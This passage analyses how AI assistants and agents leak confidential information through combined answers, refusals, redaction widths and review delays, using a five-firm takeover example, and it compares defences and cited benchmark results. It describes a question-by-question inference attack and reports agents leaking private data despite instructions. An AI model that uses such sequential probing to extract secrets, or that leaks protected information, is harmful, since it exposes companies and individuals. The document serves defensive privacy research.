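*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* shows how much an administrator must specify to get a guarantee. Its mechanism tracks what each user believes, using a model of how the facts depend on one another. In the paper's example, every patient has a 5 percent chance of lung cancer, plus 25 percentage points for regular smoking and 15 for each parent with the disease. Carl smokes, so a researcher puts his risk at 30 percent or more. If she learns that both his parents have cancer, her estimate rises to 60 percent,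 although she has seen nothing from Carl's medical record. With a limit of 50 percent, the system could confirm one parent's cancer but would then have to refuse any question about the other's. Medical research can supply numbers like these, but a company has no such model of what a competitor would conclude from hearing that its finance director flew to Oslo.

An agent also deals with several recipients, who may share what they learn with each other, and its log is rarely complete. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a benchmark in which checking only the agents' final output missed 41.7 percent of the violations. Lahjouji and Colaco write that when agents from different organisations work together, each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange.

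The argument about refusals requires fewer assumptions than the other results. It applies whenever the questioner has a short list of possibilities and knows the agent's rule.

### Five firms

Suppose a company is in takeover talks with exactly one of five firms: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood or Elm. An outsider knows this and considers each firm equally likely. The firm is in fact Dogwood. The company's assistant answers questions truthfully but refuses if the answer would name the firm. The outsider asks about each firm in turn.

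| Question | Reply | Firms still possible | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 5 | 1/5 |
| "Is it Alder?" | No | 4 | 1/4 |
| "Is it Birch?" | No | 3 | 1/3 |
| "Is it Cedar?" | No | 2 | 1/2 |
| "Is it Dogwood?" | Refusal | 1 | 1 |

A per-step check would pass all three denials, since none names the firm. The refusal then reveals the firm, because the assistant would have said "no" if the firm had been Elm.

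Checking the log helps only partly. Suppose the assistant also refuses to give a "no" that would leave a single firm. If the firm is Dogwood or Elm, the assistant refuses to answer the fourth question, and the outsider still has only a 1/2 chance of guessing which it is. But if the firm is Alder, Birch or Cedar, the assistant says "no" to any earlier names and refuses at the correct one, which reveals the firm. With five equally likely firms, this happens three times in five.

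To prevent this, the assistant must consider both possible answers before it replies, as a simulatable auditor would. A "yes" about Alder would identify the firm, so the assistant refuses the first question whatever the true answer is. It refuses the other four for the same reason, so the outsider learns nothing.

This means the assistant must withhold four denials that would be true and useful. It can't reassure Alder's employees that no takeover is planned, or correct a newspaper that has named Birch. It must also refuse in the same way every time, since a flat refusal about Dogwood and a change of subject for the others would reveal the name. It should have started refusing before the talks began, because if it freely denied such rumours last year, its refusals this year suggest that talks have begun.

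The assistant can still answer some broader questions. If the company accepts a probability of up to 1/2, the assistant may say whether the firm is one of Alder and Birch, because a "yes" leaves two firms and a "no" leaves three. After that, it must refuse every question that would narrow the list further.

Redactions can leak information in the same way as refusals. *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) gives the example of a patient's report in which the disease is blacked out, but the width of the black bar might reveal the length of its name. If the assistant released a letter with a bar seven characters wide, only Dogwood, of the five firms, would fit.

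Scoring each answer separately can favor the wrong rule. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) defines information leakage as the share of secret-containing answers that a filter misses, and paranoia as the share of harmless answers that it blocks. If the outsider asks about all five firms, an assistant that refuses only at Dogwood gets a perfect score on both measures, because it blocks the one answer that contains the secret and none of the other four. Yet its single refusal reveals the firm. An assistant that refuses all five questions keeps the secret but scores 100 percent for paranoia.

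Comparing whole conversations is a better test. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* counts a secret as safe only if the replies would be the same if the data did not contain it. A developer can adapt this by asking an agent the same questions five times, with a different firm in its confidential file each time. If a reader can tell from the replies which firm was in the file, the agent leaks. A test that finds no leak is weaker evidence, because the next outsider may ask different questions.

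The company could base the assistant's decisions on other things. With the same five questions, the results would be these:

| Basis for the decision | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reading of the log | It may notice that the denials are narrowing the list, but can still refuse at a revealing moment | The result depends on the model's skill |
| A forbidden topic | The assistant refuses every question about takeovers | Harmless denials are lost |
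| A set of approved facts | The assistant repeats what the company has cleared and adds nothing | Somebody must foresee what people will need to know |
| Limited access | The assistant doesn't know the name, so it can't reveal it | It can't help with the talks |
| A budget | The assistant stops after a fixed amount of disclosure | Somebody must price each disclosure in advance |
| The recipient and the context | It names Dogwood to the company's lawyers but not to the outsider | It must know who is entitled to what |
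| A person's judgement | An employee decides how to reply | Delay and labour |

### Letting a model read the log

A model that reads the record of past disclosures can catch unsafe combinations that nobody thought to list, even when the disclosures are in ordinary prose. In the tests where several agents each held one table, GPT-5 blocked more attacks when it could see earlier questions, but a weaker model did not.

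A fixed formula needs less skill. Panjwani's CAMP scores the types of personal detail a user has revealed, so it always gives the same verdict for the same types. But it ignores their actual values. A name and a city score the same for a John Smith in London as for the only person with a certain surname in a small town. Whatever the score, CAMP never forwards bank account, credit card or social security numbers, even in the first message.

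Ogundoyin and Ikram cite research in which models identified sensitive content 98 percent of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions. This is a reason to use a separate checker that can block a message, rather than instruct the agent to check itself.

Simulatable auditing suggests also keeping the secret from the checker. A second model could receive the outsider's question, the replies he has already had, and a description of what to protect, such as "the identity of the firm". It could not refuse only when asked about Dogwood, because it wouldn't know that Dogwood was the firm. As before, the drawback is that it would have to block the denials too. It might also still misjudge what an outsider could infer.

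### Deciding before the conversation starts

A company can also have its assistant refuse whole topics. If the assistant never discusses takeovers, its refusals depend only on the subject of the question, so they don't reveal which firm is involved, even to outsiders who compare the refusals they receive. The assistant also doesn't need to keep a log.

The best evidence for such rules comes from Kaneko and colleagues, who tried to stop agents with memory from drawing out users' personal details by telling the agent not to state, assume or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. In tests with two models, this reduced what someone could infer from the agent's records to about the same level as without memory. The replies were as helpful as before and kept most of the gain in coherence from memory. Anonymising the users' messages instead also reduced the leakage but lost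 nearly all of that gain.

Those agents had no reason to resist the instruction, and their users weren't trying to get around it. Agents under pressure are less reliable. In another benchmark that Ogundoyin and Ikram cite, agents in negotiations leaked up to 56 percent of the private information, even when explicitly told not to disclose it. It can also be unclear whether a question falls under a topic. A question about the finance director's travel doesn't mention takeovers, but if only Elm has an office in Oslo, the answer may make Elm the favourite.

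The company can go further and decide on the complete set of facts that the assistant may release. Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov show that, for databases, a set that doesn't imply the secret protects it however many questions users ask. For an assistant, the set could be a written statement that talks are under way, that they should end by March and that no factory will close. Somebody can check the whole statement without a questioner waiting. Outsiders who pool their answers learn no more than one person who has read all of it. The proof doesn't cover the assistant's own wording, so the protection is strongest if the assistant quotes the statement.

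Choosing the set is difficult because several may be equally good. Suppose the company accepts a probability of 1/3 for each remaining firm. It can then deny talks with two of the four uninvolved firms, which gives six possible pairs. If it always denied the first two uninvolved firms in alphabetical order, denying talks with Alder and Cedar would reveal that the talks were with Birch. Choosing the pair at random avoids this.

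A statement prepared in advance also doesn't cover questions nobody foresaw. If the company keeps adding facts in response to questions, it is again deciding case by case. Each new statement may be harmless by itself and still reveal something to a reader who compares it with the earlier ones.

### Giving the agent less to reveal

An assistant can't leak a name it has never received. This holds however an outsider words his question, and even if he tricks the assistant into ignoring its instructions. But the assistant also can't do work that requires the name, such as drafting a letter to Dogwood.

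Often, though, the work needs less detail than people assume. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that use a powerful model on someone else's servers to plan work on private files. Its system keeps the files on the user's side and sends the model only a description in fixed categories. A file might appear as "code, authentication module, restricted, recent", with no file name or contents. The model requests operations such as a security audit, and a local program runs them on the real files.

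The team tested this on 60 invented tasks with four planning models. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched a list of expected ones. None of the passwords, keys or personal details in the files reached the planner. With Kimi K2.5, plan quality was 0.81, compared with 0.84 when the planner saw everything. With Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Planning entirely with a small local model also kept the files private, but the best of six such models scored only 0.57.

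Ordinary redaction, which searches the text for names, keys and similar items and removes them, gave better plans (0.89 with Kimi) but missed 16.5 percent of the sensitive items. On programming tasks it missed 88 percent, mostly because passwords and connection details were written into the code in forms the search didn't match.

The perfect privacy score counts only sensitive items that appear in what the planner receives, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could infer. To test inference, Yu and colleagues gave an attacker 15 candidate files and asked which one a description matched. Random guessing was right 6.6 percent of the time, while an attacker who knew only the file's type was right 33.5 percent of the time. The separate fields were fairly harmless, but adding the file's role, such as "payment service", to its type raised the success rate to 78.6 percent, and combining the main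 fields raised it to 94.1 percent.

Access limits work best when they are in place from the start. Lahjouji and Colaco find that none of the protections they surveyed deletes or revokes data that an agent has already written to its memory or a search index.

### Putting a price on each disclosure

Yu and colleagues address the fingerprint problem by giving each file a budget. Revealing the file's type subtracts 0.5 from the budget, revealing its role subtracts 2, each tag describing its contents subtracts 1, and each link to another file subtracts 3. The local program rejects any request that would exceed what remains of the file's budget.

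A small budget makes the planner less useful. Plan quality was 0.80 with the standard budget, 0.80 with three quarters of it, 0.64 with half and 0.51 with a quarter. When the budgets carried over through 58 tasks, average quality barely changed, but the budgets ran out in every area of work. Quality on programming tasks, which kept returning to the same files, fell from 0.75 to 0.52.

The researchers present the amount each disclosure deducts from the budget as a practical rule, not a guarantee. They ran the attack without a budget, so it shows why a limit is needed but not whether theirs is low enough. Disclosing a file's type and role deducts only 2.5 in total, yet those two fields are enough for the attacker to pick the right file nearly four times in five. A budget that allows both therefore gives little protection against someone who knows the candidates. The system deducts nothing for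 a rejection, but because each tag and link adds to the deduction, a rejection can suggest that a file has many of them.

The five firms show why an agent must decide how many bits to count for a question before it looks at the answer. *A Precise Information Flow Measure from Imprecise Probabilities* describes a policy that caps the number of bits a system may leak. Identifying one firm out of five takes about 2.3 bits. The first three denials reveal about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 bits, so a cap of one bit would allow two of them. But a "yes" to the first question reveals all 2.3 bits at once. If the assistant counted the bits in the true answer, it would refuse a question about Dogwood even if it came first. Because it would have answered if the truth were "no", the refusal would reveal the "yes". If it counted the bits in whichever answer reveals more, it would refuse every question about a single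 firm.

Differential privacy avoids such guesses about prices, but it adds random errors, which are hardly acceptable when a company states whom it is negotiating with. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that even an agent that mostly works with databases may combine a noisy count, a permission check and a document search in a single task, and that there is no method yet for adding up what these reveal.

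### Asking who receives the information

The approaches so far limit what an outsider can infer. But the assistant has to tell the company's lawyers that the firm is Dogwood, and a rule that treats every recipient alike would prevent that. Under a theory called contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on its context, including who sends the information, who receives it and what norms apply between them. For example, a hospital may properly send a patient's diagnosis to her doctor but not to her employer.

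Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter for groups of agents. It looks for protected values in each message and disguises them only if the recipient isn't entitled to them. Without a filter, 96.7 percent of the unauthorised disclosures in their test got through. Their filter cut this to 29.3 percent, close to the 28.3 percent that got through when every detected value was removed. But it preserved 94.1 percent of the authorised disclosures, while removing every detected value preserved only 20.5 percent.

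This is a strong case for taking the recipient into account. In nearly all the disclosures that still got through, the filter hadn't recognised the value, so a better rule about recipients wouldn't have stopped them. The filter also depends on a list of who may know what. The researchers took theirs from their scenario descriptions, but a real company would have to write one and keep it up to date. The agent also has to know who the recipient is, and of the seven channels they studied, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory named one.

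Without such a list, the model has to judge what is appropriate. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study in which models' agreement with people on this question fell from 0.8 to 0.1 as the situations became more complex.

Judging the context also doesn't prevent inference. It may be proper to tell Alder's staff that their firm isn't involved, and to tell the staff of Birch, Cedar and Elm the same about theirs, but anyone who hears all four denials knows that the firm is Dogwood. An agent therefore needs to check both whether this person should have this information and what they could infer by combining it with what they already know.

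### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A person may know something the agent doesn't, such as that two of the people asking are married to each other. A person can also respond in ways the agent can't, such as by issuing a public statement. In Yu and colleagues' system, the local program passes ambiguous or high-risk steps to a person. Lahjouji and Colaco see a place for human approval before high-stakes actions, but they class human oversight and negotiation over privacy as an early-stage protection for agents.

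A human reviewer who sees only the latest message is making a per-step check. To judge whether the assistant can safely say "not Cedar", the reviewer needs to know that it has already ruled out Alder and Birch. Even with the whole log, a reviewer is unlikely to spot a combination that takes a computer some work to find. If an assistant handles 2,000 messages a day and refers 5 percent of them for review, someone has to make 100 of these decisions a day and will probably start approving them without much thought.

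Referring a question can reveal the answer. If the assistant replies about Alder, Birch and Cedar within seconds but takes an hour over Dogwood, the outsider can infer the answer about Dogwood from the delay. To prevent this, the assistant has to refer questions about all five firms or none of them.

Employees' judgement may therefore be more useful to a company before a conversation than during it. An employee who chooses the forbidden topics, approves a statement or keeps a file out of the assistant's reach makes one decision that covers every later conversation. The employee can spend a day on that decision without outsiders learning anything from the delay.
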